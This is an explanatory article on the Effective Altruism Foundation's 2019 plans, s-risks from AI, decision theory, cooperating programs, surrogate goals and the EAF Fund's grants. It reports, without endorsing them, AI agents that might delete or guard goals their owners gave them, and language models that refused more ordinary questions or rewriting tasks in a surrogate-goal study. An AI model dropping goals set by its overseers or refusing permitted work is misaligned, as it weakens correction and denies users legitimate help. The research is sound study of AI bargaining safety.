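# The Effective Altruism Foundation's Plans for 2019 and Its Priorities for Reducing S-Risks from AI

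## The foundation, the idea of s-risks and the December 2018 plan

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a charity devoted mainly to reducing suffering, with its office in Berlin and its legal seat in Basel. It was part of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. On 4 December 2018, EAF published its plans for 2019 on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Its top concern was the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Risks of suffering on this scale are called suffering risks, or s-risks. EAF and its research arm took the name Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020, and the EAF legal entity has been in formal liquidation since December 2024.

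A year before the plan, s-risks were one of several areas the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) worked on. EAF budgeted about 954,000 Swiss francs for 2018, a third of it for the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), its research project on s-risks. Another 28% was for community building, which paid for staff to support 32 local effective altruism groups in German-speaking countries. Fundraising received 24%, mainly for Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which had raised around €3 million from the poker community since 2014. The remainder covered a largely separate project on wild animal suffering. EAF had also started a ballot initiative in Zurich in 2016 that would commit a share of the city's budget to effective development charities.

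By December 2018 the staff were handing the local groups to other organisations and closing the Zurich initiative, and they planned to keep REG going without expanding it. They made these changes partly because poker fundraising had reached its limit and attempts to copy it in e-sports, fantasy sports and finance had failed, and partly because of their views about where effort does the most good. In the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Donation Recommendations 2018*, the staff traced their focus to two beliefs, that the long-term future matters overwhelmingly and that AI has a significant chance of transforming civilisation soon.

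In *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, a 2017 talk for FRI, Max Daniel explained how AI could lead to suffering. He pointed to two technologies: software that can feel, and AI far more capable than people, which could spread such software through space. Suffering could result without anyone being cruel. Engineers might overlook the suffering of minds that cannot report it. An AI indifferent to suffering might simulate feeling creatures because doing so was useful to it. Rivals in a conflict might do terrible things that none of them wanted for their own sake, as countries do in wars.

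### What counts as an s-risk

FRI researchers Sotala and Gloor (2017) gave the early definition in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They defined an s-risk as a risk whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering of astronomical extent, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". They meant "astronomical" literally, citing estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity might settle tens of millions of galaxies. At that scale, even a small share of hellish lives would outweigh all the suffering in Earth's history.

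Sotala and Gloor also separated outcomes by how the suffering compares with the happiness. In a "net suffering outcome", people with mostly miserable lives outnumber people with mostly happy ones at some point in time. In a "pan-generational" one, the same is true of everyone who will ever live. But a future can meet the definition of an s-risk without being either, if some fraction of a vast population suffers terribly, however happy everyone else is.

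That caused trouble in November 2018, when EAF launched the EAF Fund, a grant fund for s-risk work. The fund's mission statement at first treated "worst-case risks" and "s-risks" as the same thing. In the comments on *Launching the EAF Fund*, a reader objected with an example from FRI's own explanation of the term, in which a future containing 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones would count as an s-risk. That is ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one. The reader thought such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome" and asked whether the fund's managers really regarded human extinction as benign by comparison.

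One of the three managers replied that they would change the wording, and the mission became reducing the *worst* s-risks. The manager admitted holding the view that worried the reader, while Jonas Vollmer, another of the three, thought the big, mostly happy future vastly better than extinction. The manager said this difference would not affect grants, because the managers wanted to avoid anything that was weakly positive on some plausible moral views and very negative on others. This was a promise about how they would act, and it did not change the definition. Another reply from the fund's side accepted that moving probability from s-risks towards extinction could sometimes be justified, but only for futures that are uncontroversially terrible or that hold most of the expected suffering. The writer doubted that a future with ten billion happy people per unhappy one was among them.

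The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) later adopted a different definition, which appears in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor that they last edited in August 2019. The essay defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts, where "significant" means relative to the expected future suffering that people can do something about. It still uses the example that started the quarrel to illustrate an s-risk that is not an existential risk. Under the new definition, the example counts as an s-risk only if 10^25 unhappy beings are a lot compared with what one expects anyway.

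Another reader of the Effective Altruism Foundation announcement found a problem with the new version of the definition. Suppose a catastrophe is 99.9999999% certain and would cause an enormous amount of suffering, S. Expected future suffering already includes almost all of S, so if the catastrophe happened, suffering would exceed the expected amount by only a billionth of S. If an s-risk is an event that raises suffering well above what we expect, this catastrophe doesn't count as one. The reader suggested comparing the world in which the event happens with the world in which it doesn't. The difference is then all of S, so the catastrophe qualifies.

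The same reader pointed out that, with this repair, whether one event counts as an s-risk can depend on how likely an unrelated event is. Suppose event A would cause 1 unit of suffering and has a 10% chance, while event B would cause 1,000 units and has a one-in-a-million chance. Expected suffering is about 0.1 units, and A is an s-risk. If the chance of B rises to 50%, expected suffering rises to about 500 units, and A no longer counts, although it is as likely and as severe as before. This may be tolerable for a term that exists to direct effort, since someone who learned that B was likely probably should turn to B. But it is a poor way to pick out a fixed class of catastrophes, which is how most people use the word "risk".

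### Why some moral views put s-risks first

Almost everyone can agree that an s-risk, on any of these definitions, would be bad. Putting s-risks ahead of human extinction is more contentious, and EAF's staff relied on what they called suffering-focused ethics to justify it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) applies the term to any moral view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. Most such views allow that other things matter too.

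The essay bases its case on intuitions, some of which it illustrates with thought experiments. In one, you can fly to an empty planet and create a million happy beings, or fly to an inhabited one and rescue a thousand beings from misery. Many people would rescue the thousand first, which suggests that they care more about helping existing beings than about adding happy ones. In another, you can die painlessly now, or undergo the worst possible torture for a week and then enjoy forty years of bliss. Someone who chooses the painless death seems to think that no amount of happiness makes up for torture, at least in their own life. The essay concedes that others would choose the torture and the bliss, but that does not mean they may make the same trade on behalf of somebody else.

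Gloor drew the practical conclusion in "Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems" (2018). He called a view downside-focused if in practice it recommends making bad things less likely ahead of making very good things more likely. For example, things might continue forever as they are now in 10% of possible futures, with all suffering confined to Earth, while in another 10% a civilisation settles space and fills it with misery. Turning all the Earthbound futures into paradises would prevent far less suffering than cutting the chance of the cosmic disaster by one percentage point, so a person with a downside-focused view should work on preventing the disaster.

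Extinction looks different on downside-focused views, because it would rule out most of the ways humans could cause suffering across space. Gloor guessed that a nuclear or biological catastrophe had an 80–93% chance of merely delaying the settlement of space, which means that preventing all such catastrophes would make settlement about 10–20% more likely. He tentatively judged that, counting only downsides, the harm from making settlement more likely outweighed the benefit of greater stability. He made an exception for AI, because an AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity and then settle space itself. He therefore thought that work on aligning AI with human values was probably good on downside-focused views too, provided that researchers guard against near misses that turn out worse than plain failure. He also did not favour letting humanity die out. Most people's values weigh heavily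 against extinction, and he argued that those who care most about suffering should cooperate with them and look for safer ways to improve the future.

How much of this survives depends heavily on two numbers. Althaus and Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures. Write H for expected future happiness, S for expected future suffering, and r for the units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. Buying more tickets is then good only if

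H / S > r.

The Effective Altruism Foundation staff thought very good futures were only about 100 times as likely as very bad ones. If the good and bad futures are equally large, H/S is about 100, and someone should welcome humanity's survival if they set r at 10 but not if they set it at 1,000. Gloor put the threshold for a downside-focused view at an r of perhaps 100 to 1,000. Some prominent effective altruists, however, had privately estimated H/S at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor thought this estimate badly overconfident, but if it is right, even someone who sets r at 1,000 should welcome humanity's survival.

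EAF's staff named critics of both numbers. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Neil Sinhababu reject giving suffering extra weight. Greaves has argued that it is remarkably hard to build an acceptable theory on which adding a happy person to the world is neutral, and Sotala and Gloor acknowledge this difficulty. The versions that avoid the problem imply that a new life is neutral at best, and only if it contains no suffering or frustrated desire. Classical utilitarians, who treat happiness and suffering as symmetrical, may accept astronomical suffering in exchange for even more happiness. On the second number, the staff cited Ben West's and Paul Christiano's reasons to expect good futures, and largely agreed with them.

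A different reply is that humanity should survive first and leave the moral question to wiser descendants. Gloor's answer seems right to me, but he grants that it is incomplete.

He argued that careful and compassionate descendants are the least likely to let an s-risk happen. The danger lies in futures where such people are not in charge, and waiting does nothing about those futures.

The probability of s-risks remains the weakest part of the case for prioritizing them. In 2017 Daniel argued that they were not much less likely than extinction caused by superintelligent AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's later *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, and relies more on how few people work on s-risks.

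### The plan for 2019

Vollmer, EAF's co-executive director, posted the plan on the EA Forum. The version on the foundation's site also names Stefan Torges as an author; he had become co-executive director alongside Vollmer during 2018. *Our plans for 2019* begins with the work ahead: research on conflict between AI systems and on limiting the harm when AI fails, support for outside researchers, and grants. It then covers money, who should donate, and a review of 2018.

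The foundation expected to spend $925,000 in 2019, with the equivalent of 12 full-time staff. It held $1.4 million in reserve, enough for 18 months, so the work planned for 2019 was already covered. It aimed to raise $400,000 by the end of 2018 to extend the reserves to 24 months. If reserves exceeded 24 months, the directors would "very strongly consider" passing the surplus to the EAF Fund. The foundation's financial weakness was its reliance on a very small number of donors for 80% of its funding.

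Torges and Vollmer wrote that donors undecided between causes or organisations had a reason to give elsewhere that year, because EAF's finances had improved so much. They recommended EAF to people who held suffering-focused views and wanted to improve the long-term future. They thought it might also suit people who considered s-risks neglected relative to how much could be done about them, or who were unusually pessimistic about the future, and they found neglect the better reason. Donors could no longer earmark gifts for REG or FRI, except perhaps large ones.

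Their list of achievements for 2018 opened with five publications:

- "Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering"
- "Robust program equilibrium"
- "Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats"
- "Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems"
- "Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems"

Staff had also held over 80 coaching sessions on choosing causes and careers. In a preliminary evaluation, EAF estimated that the resulting changes in career plans were worth at least $400,000 in donations to EAF, or about $5,000 a session. The EAF Fund had opened and made two grants. The foundation expected to raise more than $4 million for effective altruist causes over the year, of which only about 15% would go to work on the long-term future.

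That last percentage helps explain one of the mistakes they listed. EAF's fundraising suited established charities, but the directors now wanted to fund individual scholars and little-known research groups. They wrote that they had changed strategy too slowly in response, which led them to misallocate staff time. They also regretted not having consolidated their internal research or published a research agenda, which would have helped people inside and outside the foundation coordinate. They had too few operations staff, which put excessive pressure on the rest, and they had given too little attention to diversity and professional development. Promising conversations with major philanthropists had mostly come to nothing.

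A commenter on the Forum asked what EAF's research offered that other groups' did not, and what evidence showed it was useful. Vollmer replied that it differed in its philosophical focus, which in practice meant conflict involving AI systems. The public evidence he gave was modest: a good reception for Daniel's talk on the forum LessWrong, and citations in the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. He added that researchers at other organisations had usually been positive in person, though some found the presentation too long and too broad, and thought the work was likely to strike newcomers as absurd.

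## The research priorities: conflict between AI systems and limiting the harm of failure

Torges and Vollmer planned research in three areas for 2019: decision theory and bargaining, fail-safe measures, and macrostrategy. Decision theory and bargaining covers how AI systems make choices and reach agreements with one another. Fail-safe measures are design choices that reduce the harm if an AI system or a negotiation fails. Macrostrategy is the study of which broad interventions most improve the long-term future, and Gloor's essay on downside-focused views is an example. When the Effective Altruism Foundation launched its grant fund, it said that macrostrategy research might uncover considerations that would change its priorities.

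EAF also aimed to learn how decision theory and AI governance could help prevent conflicts involving AI systems. It wanted to understand how different approaches to aligning AI with human values can fail, how bad each failure would be, and how to make the approaches more robust. Because some failures are much worse than others, EAF wanted to favour approaches whose failures would do the least harm.

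### Why conflict came first

S-risks could arise from malevolence, accidents or conflict. Malevolence requires someone who both wants others to suffer and has enormous power. Accidents can happen without anyone being cruel, as Daniel's examples showed, but most goals give an AI no reason to prefer that people suffer rather than not exist.

Threats can give an AI system a reason to cause suffering. An agent that wants resources can gain by threatening whatever its target most wants to avoid, and if the target is altruistic, that may be suffering. The threatener would much rather get the resources than cause suffering. But a threat works only if the target believes it, and a threatener that misjudges how the target will respond may end up carrying it out.

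Aligning an AI with human values would not remove this danger. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Tobias Baumann pointed out that an AI that has learned what people value and controls important resources is an attractive target for extortion. Other AI systems might threaten to do whatever most effectively violates human preferences, such as killing people.

The Center on Long-Term Risk later judged that suffering that agents cause deliberately is among the largest s-risks in expectation. It thought that designing AI systems to be more cooperative was one of the most promising responses, and that everyone interested in the long-run future should value it, whatever weight they give to suffering.

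The argument shows how a motive could arise but includes no estimate of how often anyone would carry out a threat. Carrying one out leaves both sides worse off, so two agents that understood each other perfectly would usually have reason to avoid it. Conflict should be the top priority only if powerful AI systems will remain uncertain about each other or will commit to threats before they know how the other side will respond.

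### Whose decision theory an AI follows

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, including when others can predict or copy its choice. In its best-known puzzle, Newcomb's problem, you can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 90% of the time has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

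Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome you should expect if you learn that you have taken it. Taking only the opaque box is good evidence that it is full, so that choice is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Your choice can't change what is already in the box, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more.

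The same disagreement arises when two copies of an AI must each decide whether to cooperate. Evidential reasoning favours cooperating because the other copy will probably make the same choice, while causal reasoning gives no weight to that correlation. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems could face such choices far more often than people do.

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld, then a researcher at FRI, studied an AI that chooses actions to maximise a score from an overseer. This is a simple model of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns from rewards. He assumed that the overseer scores an action by estimating how much good it did. The agent uses one decision theory to predict its score, and the overseer uses one to calculate it. Oesterheld asked which theory determines what the agent does if the two disagree.

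The answer depends on what the overseer observes before giving the score. If it sees how much money the agent won in Newcomb's problem, the score reflects that amount. A causal agent then takes both boxes and an evidential agent takes one, whichever decision theory the overseer uses.

Suppose the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took. An evidential overseer gives a score of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. Even a causal agent will take one box, because doing so causes the higher score. A causal overseer always scores taking both boxes 1,000 points higher, so the agent takes both, whichever decision theory it uses.

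Let U be the utility achieved, a the action, and o the overseer's observation of the world. An evidential overseer gives the score E[U | a, o], the expected utility given the action and the observation. A causal overseer gives E[U | do(a), o], where do(a) means that someone set the action from outside, so it is no longer evidence about what came before it. If o already reveals U, the two scores are equal. If o reveals nothing, they can differ, and the agent pursues whichever one the overseer uses.

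A designer who wants the overseer's theory to prevail should therefore have the overseer score each action before seeing the results. This makes the scores less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer considers both the action and the results, the designer must make sure the overseer and the agent use the same theory.

Oesterheld proved this only for single decisions by an agent that has already learned how its world works, and he left open which theory existing reinforcement learning systems follow. His model also excludes the link between two copies of the same program, which standard causal diagrams can't represent. The omission is awkward because copies are one of the main reasons to expect these problems in AI. He noted that the proofs still work if causation is redefined to include such links, and he expected the result to hold more generally.

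### Programs that cooperate

Another line of research was on how AI systems could cooperate even if each cared only about its own payoff. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each.

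In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version in which the players submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else, neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is an equilibrium. But an extra space in one copy's code would make both programs defect.

Having each program simulate the other and copy what it does would be more robust, but each would then simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and does whatever the opponent did.

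Say ε is 0.05. When two copies meet, one will probably simulate the other, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. But every program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain eventually ends, after 19 simulations on average. The last program always cooperates, and each earlier program copies the one it simulated, so both real players cooperate and get 3 each.

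An opponent that always defects does much worse. In 5% of games Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately and the defector gets 5. In the other 95% it simulates the defector, sees it defect and defects too, so the defector gets 1. On average the defector gets

0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2,

instead of the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Defecting half the time is better than always defecting, but still brings only about 2.3. A smaller ε would leave defectors with even less, at the price of more computation: with ε at 0.01, two copies would need 99 simulations on average.

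Other researchers had designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that their opponent will. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, noted that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas Oesterheld's program only needs to run the network. They also described a serious limit, which is that in a three-player game each program would need to simulate two others. Each simulation would then start 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations would grow exponentially.

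Cooper and colleagues fixed this by letting each program control the random numbers that its simulations receive, so that every simulation is closer to stopping than the one that started it. If all the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could force that player down to. Without a shared source, simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's copy-checking programs can.

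Another drawback came up in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP in which its host, Daniel Filan (2026), interviewed Oesterheld. The program cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, so it gets 3 when it could get 5. Oesterheld replied that this is hard to fix and may not be a mistake, since a program that looks easy to exploit might come from someone who also sometimes submits programs that punish exploiters.

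The harder problem for AI is that developers would have to reveal their code and trust that the other side was running the code it had revealed. Oesterheld told Filan that trading firms, for instance, don't want competitors to see how their programs work. Even with full transparency, cooperation is only one possible equilibrium. Two programs that always defect form another, and copy-checking programs can sustain a lopsided deal in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player would get 1.8 and the second 3.8. Both prefer this to the 1 they would each get from mutual defection, but they disagree about whether it is better than 3 each. If they hold out for different deals, they may still end up in conflict.

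### Surrogate goals

As a fail-safe for negotiations that go wrong, someone can give an AI agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to make threats target something its owner doesn't care about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann's 2017 post introduced the name. Baumann imagined someone who fears death deciding to care strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. The hope is that an extortionist will then threaten to make the sphere rather than to kill.

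For example, suppose Alice demands $300 from Bob and threatens to spend $100 on a smear campaign that would do him $500 of harm. Bob has left the decision to an AI agent, which gives in 70% of the time. His expected loss is 0.7 × $300 + 0.3 × $500 = $360, and Alice's expected gain is 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $100 = $180.

Bob now gives his agent the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. If she threatens to burn it, the agent responds just as it would to the smear campaign. Bob still loses $300 when the agent gives in, but he loses nothing when it refuses.

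| Alice's threat | How often the agent gives in | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smear campaign | 70% | $180 | $360 |
| Burning $100 | 70% | $180 | $210 |
| Burning $100 | 50% | $100 | $150 |

Bob wouldn't get the outcome in the last row, which looks best for him, because Alice would gain only $100 from threatening to burn the money. She would go back to the smear campaign, and Bob's expected loss would return to $360. This is why Baumann wanted surrogate goals to leave threats about as attractive as before. More attractive threats would encourage extortion. If threats became less attractive, extortionists could also have a reason to punish people for adopting surrogate goals, by targeting what those people really care about.

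The example doesn't depend on the agent giving in exactly 70% of the time. If it gives in to either threat with probability p, Alice's expected gain is 300p − 100(1 − p) in both cases, while the surrogate goal saves Bob 500(1 − p), which is never negative. In 2022 Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised this idea as a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. Bob doesn't need to know how strong his bargaining position is. If he offered Alice a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to estimate how much she could otherwise extract.

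The plan works only if Alice believes that the agent will treat burned money as seriously as a smear campaign. If she thinks it is bluffing, she will threaten the smear campaign as before, and the surrogate goal will leave Bob no better or worse off.

Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, described two obstacles, one of which is private information. Suppose Alice owns unsold advertising space, so the smear campaign would cost her only $40. Threatening it is now worth 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $40 = $198 to her, more than the $180 she expects from threatening to burn $100. Bob could make her prefer the burning threat again by having his agent give in to it 75% of the time, which would raise her expected gain to $200 and his expected loss to $225. But he doesn't know what the campaign would cost her, so he might concede too little to keep her from threatening it, or more than he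 needs to. Baumann (2019) set out to model this problem mathematically in *Surrogate goals and private information*.

The other obstacle is making a surrogate goal credible without interfering with the agent's real work. People often judge what an agent cares about by what it does. Alice can see Bob's agent protecting his business every day, but an agent that doesn't waste his money will do nothing to prevent the burning of banknotes until someone makes a threat, so she has no evidence of the surrogate goal. The agent could spend some of Bob's money on preventing burning to convince her, but Baumann preferred building AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect.

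Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, thought it would fail because the agent would not want to keep its new goal. An agent that truly cares about burned money has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to making no further changes, but admitted that it was unclear how to build in such a commitment.

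He also had no settled answer for situations with many agents. If each member of a family has a different surrogate goal, an extortionist might still prefer to threaten to kill one of them, because that affects the whole family, while a threat against one surrogate goal affects only one person.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

The first experiments on surrogate goals tested one part of the proposal, whether an AI agent can respond to a harmless threat as it would to a harmful one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, April 2026) used 101 scenarios that GPT-4 drafted and the researchers checked. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours or to burn an equal amount of its own money, and the language model decides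 whether to give in. Because the threats were written in advance, the experiments did not test whether a real extortionist would believe in the surrogate goal and change targets.

They compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** the researchers explain surrogate goals to the model and instruct it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they train the model further on examples, so that it responds to burning threats as it would to harmful ones.
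- **Three steps:** the model decides whether the text contains a burning threat, rewrites any such threat as a harmful one, and responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
- **Three steps with fine-tuning:** the same procedure, with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

For each scenario, the researchers sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. They compared how often it gave in to the harmful threat before they introduced the surrogate goal with how often it gave in to the burning threat afterwards. They squared the difference and averaged over all scenarios, correcting for sampling noise. For example, a model that gave in to rumours 70% of the time but to burning 50% would score 0.2² = 0.04 on that scenario. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of roughly 3 percentage points.

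Fine-tuning produced the closest match, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The simple prompt doesn't hide the fact that burning the money won't hurt the user, which may make the model less likely to give in. In the three-step method, the final conversation contains an ordinary harmful threat and no mention of surrogate goals, so the model should respond as it normally would if it has detected and rewritten the threat correctly. Fine-tuning trains the model directly on the desired responses, and it worked best when those came from the model itself rather than from the more powerful GPT-4.

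A surrogate goal could also do harm outside negotiations. For instance, Bob wouldn't want his agent spending his money to stop an artist from burning banknotes. To test this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from burning although nobody had made a threat. They estimated, by a rough conversion from squared differences, that the three-step method changed the model's behaviour by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, while fine-tuning changed it by about 9%. The three-step method has an advantage here because a model that detects no threat to burn money responds to the original text. The method also had little or no effect on tests of general ability, whereas the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus perform much worse, apparently because it refused more questions. The researchers judged the three-step method best overall.

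They used models from 2023 and 2024 and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model also refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method yielded results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios. The models could only give in or refuse, so it was easy to specify the matching response to a threat to burn money. A real business facing a smear campaign might run its own advertisements to repair the damage, and it is unclear what its agent's equivalent response should be when the threat is to burn money.

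## The fund, the workshops and what was delivered in 2019

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wanted more research than its own team could do, and its directors conceded that universities, AI companies and other effective altruist organisations often gave researchers a better environment than EAF could. It therefore planned to act as a network, paying outsiders through the EAF Fund, bringing researchers together and advising people who wanted to work on s-risks. The results would depend on how many qualified people wanted to do such work, which the directors didn't know. They promised to reassess after six and twelve months.

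The main promises turned out as follows.

| Plan for 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Allocate $400,000–$1.5 million from the EAF Fund in its first year | Six grants worth $221,306, with $600,000 left over |
| Hire a grantmaking researcher | Post not filled |
| Host a research workshop | Three workshops |
| Publish a research agenda | Published by December 2019 |
| Advise people on careers and research | 13 people advised |
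| Try out operations support for individual researchers | Started, along with scholarships |
| Offer philanthropic advice to bring in more money for grants | Plans to approach wealthy individuals dropped |
| Hand over community building | Done, with difficulties in Germany |
| Finish the Zurich ballot initiative | City aid budget raised from $3 million to $8 million a year |
| Keep raising several million dollars a year for other charities | Continued |
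| Spend $925,000 | About $1.4 million spent |

In December 2019 EAF still estimated its spending for the year at $1.125 million. The final figure was higher because of exchange rates and unexpected costs, especially for travel and moving the office to London.

### The EAF Fund

The fund made its first grant in September 2018, two months before its public launch. Its first-tier priorities were decision theory, AI alignment and fail-safe architectures, macrostrategy, and AI governance (the norms and rules for developing AI). Its second-tier priorities were the theory and history of conflict, which might hold lessons for conflicts between AI systems, and moral circle expansion, the effort to win moral consideration for all sentient beings. The Effective Altruism Foundation expected most s-risks to involve nonhuman minds, probably digital ones, so wider compassion might protect those minds. But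 it thought there were more direct ways to influence AI, such as technical work to prevent conflict.

Lukas Gloor, Brian Tomasik and Jonas Vollmer managed the fund and decided on grants by simple majority. Gloor was responsible for EAF's priorities, and Tomasik had helped to found FRI and still advised it. All three were close to EAF. EAF said this was because no senior academic could yet judge a proposal by its likely effect on s-risks, although the managers would consult experts on particular subjects.

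EAF also promised never to use the fund for its own work, which removed a conflict of interest. It still recommended that donors give to EAF rather than to the fund, unless a matching scheme would double their gift to the fund. One reason was that EAF could pass donations on to the fund later, but the promise prevented it from moving money the other way. The staff also thought that research into how to reduce s-risks was more urgent than paying for specific interventions.

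Apart from the dispute over the definition of s-risks, readers of the Effective Altruism Foundation's launch announcement had two main complaints. One reader noticed that the priority areas would suit almost any funder worried about AI. Vollmer agreed. He was most interested in people working on s-risk questions within those areas, but he expected the research to help in other ways too. Work on decision theory, for example, might make mutually beneficial trade more likely and so improve the chance of the very best futures. He was even open to funding established groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI safety in general. The overlap helps cooperation with people who don't prioritise s-risks, but it makes it harder for donors to tell what their money adds to s-risk work.

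Another reader complained that the name "EAF Fund" told donors nothing about its purpose and suggested something like "suffering reduction fund". The fund's team had considered "S-risk Fund" but thought it would make it harder to raise money from people unfamiliar with the idea, such as poker players. This worried the reader, because people who don't understand a fund's purpose may give mainly because they know the person asking. The team replied that it always told donors the money was for reducing suffering in the long-term future. Where donors had no opinion on questions such as population ethics, the team thought a fund could adopt any plausible view held by a significant part of the community. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of deceiving donors, but it doesn't explain why a clearer name would have been bad. The fund was later renamed the CLR Fund, which doesn't describe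 its purpose either.

The first two grants went to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina. Rethink Priorities received $26,000, mostly to survey effective altruists' views on population ethics, or how to value lives that might or might not come into existence. The managers hoped people would cooperate more easily if they knew each other's values. Part of the money paid for a survey of public attitudes to reducing wild animal suffering.

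Kokotajlo received $27,450 to give up teaching for a year, which would double his research time. He was to study acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate or affect each other cooperate because each predicts what the other will do. His work in 2019 included a post on what he called commitment races. An agent that commits early to a tough demand can force others to adjust to it, so every agent has a reason to commit before it has thought carefully. Two AI systems that must agree on how to divide $10 will get nothing if each has already committed to accepting no less than $7, although each would have preferred $5 to nothing.

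### The first application round

The EAF Fund (2019) had about $800,000 available for its first open call, which had a deadline of 12 August. It invited applications for research and for "capacity-building", which included scholarships, workshops and self-study. The research topics included surrogate goals, programs that read each other's code, and how people would behave in high-stakes dealings with advanced AI, which hardly anyone had studied.

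The managers advised most applicants not to focus on s-risks in AI policy, because they thought the field was too young for that. They also expected the round to be most worthwhile for people who already knew EAF's work. They planned another round before the end of 2019, but only one took place that year.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* page explains why the managers made each of that year's six grants.

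| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Arif Ahmed, Cambridge philosopher | $81,503 | A year without teaching, to research evidential decision theory and write a book |
| Tobias Pulver | $63,456 | A master's degree in Zurich, towards a career in AI policy |
| Wild Animal Initiative | $39,200 | Research on wild animal welfare and the long-term future |
| Four researchers modelling cooperation | $20,000 | Simulations of races to build powerful AI |
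| Jaime Sevilla | $12,147 | A model of when actions are time-sensitive |
| Riley Harris, economics student | $5,000 | Travel to summer schools and conferences |

Even with the two grants from 2018, the total is $274,756, well below the low end of the forecast. The fund also went more than nine months without paying out a grant, although EAF had expected to make grants at least every six months. The fund had enough money to make more grants, since its balance had grown from $68,638 at the launch to about $800,000 by the end of July.

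EAF attributed this partly to its failure to fill the grantmaking post. It had made two job offers that year, one for this post and one for an operations role. One candidate declined, and the other started work but stayed only a few months. The directors later thought they should have hired more slowly and first worked out what the jobs involved.

The managers' reasons for the grants suggest that they also lacked proposals they were keen on. They didn't think the Wild Animal Initiative's research contributed to their main priorities, and they funded it partly because they had so much money. They thought Sevilla's research was unlikely to produce significant new insights. The four researchers modelling AI races had asked for $75,000. One reviewer was tentatively negative, and another doubted that anyone could yet learn anything useful about AI from such simulations. The managers gave them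 $20,000, mainly as an investment in their careers, and encouraged them to consider other research.

Ahmed's grant was the only large one for research squarely within the first tier, and the managers were unsure whether his work would ever apply to AI safety. Pulver had been on EAF's staff, and two of the three managers had worked with him. The managers considered the conflict of interest and made the grant anyway, noting that grants to people they already knew were especially cost-effective to make. That may be true, because they didn't have time to check strangers' work. But the grantmaking researcher was supposed to find good candidates the managers didn't know, and without one the fund had to rely more on its existing network.

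The fund had also planned to try ways of evaluating past grants, perhaps by making predictions about them. Its public grant list includes detailed reasons for the early grants but little about results, so it is hard to judge whether the managers' bets on people's careers succeeded.

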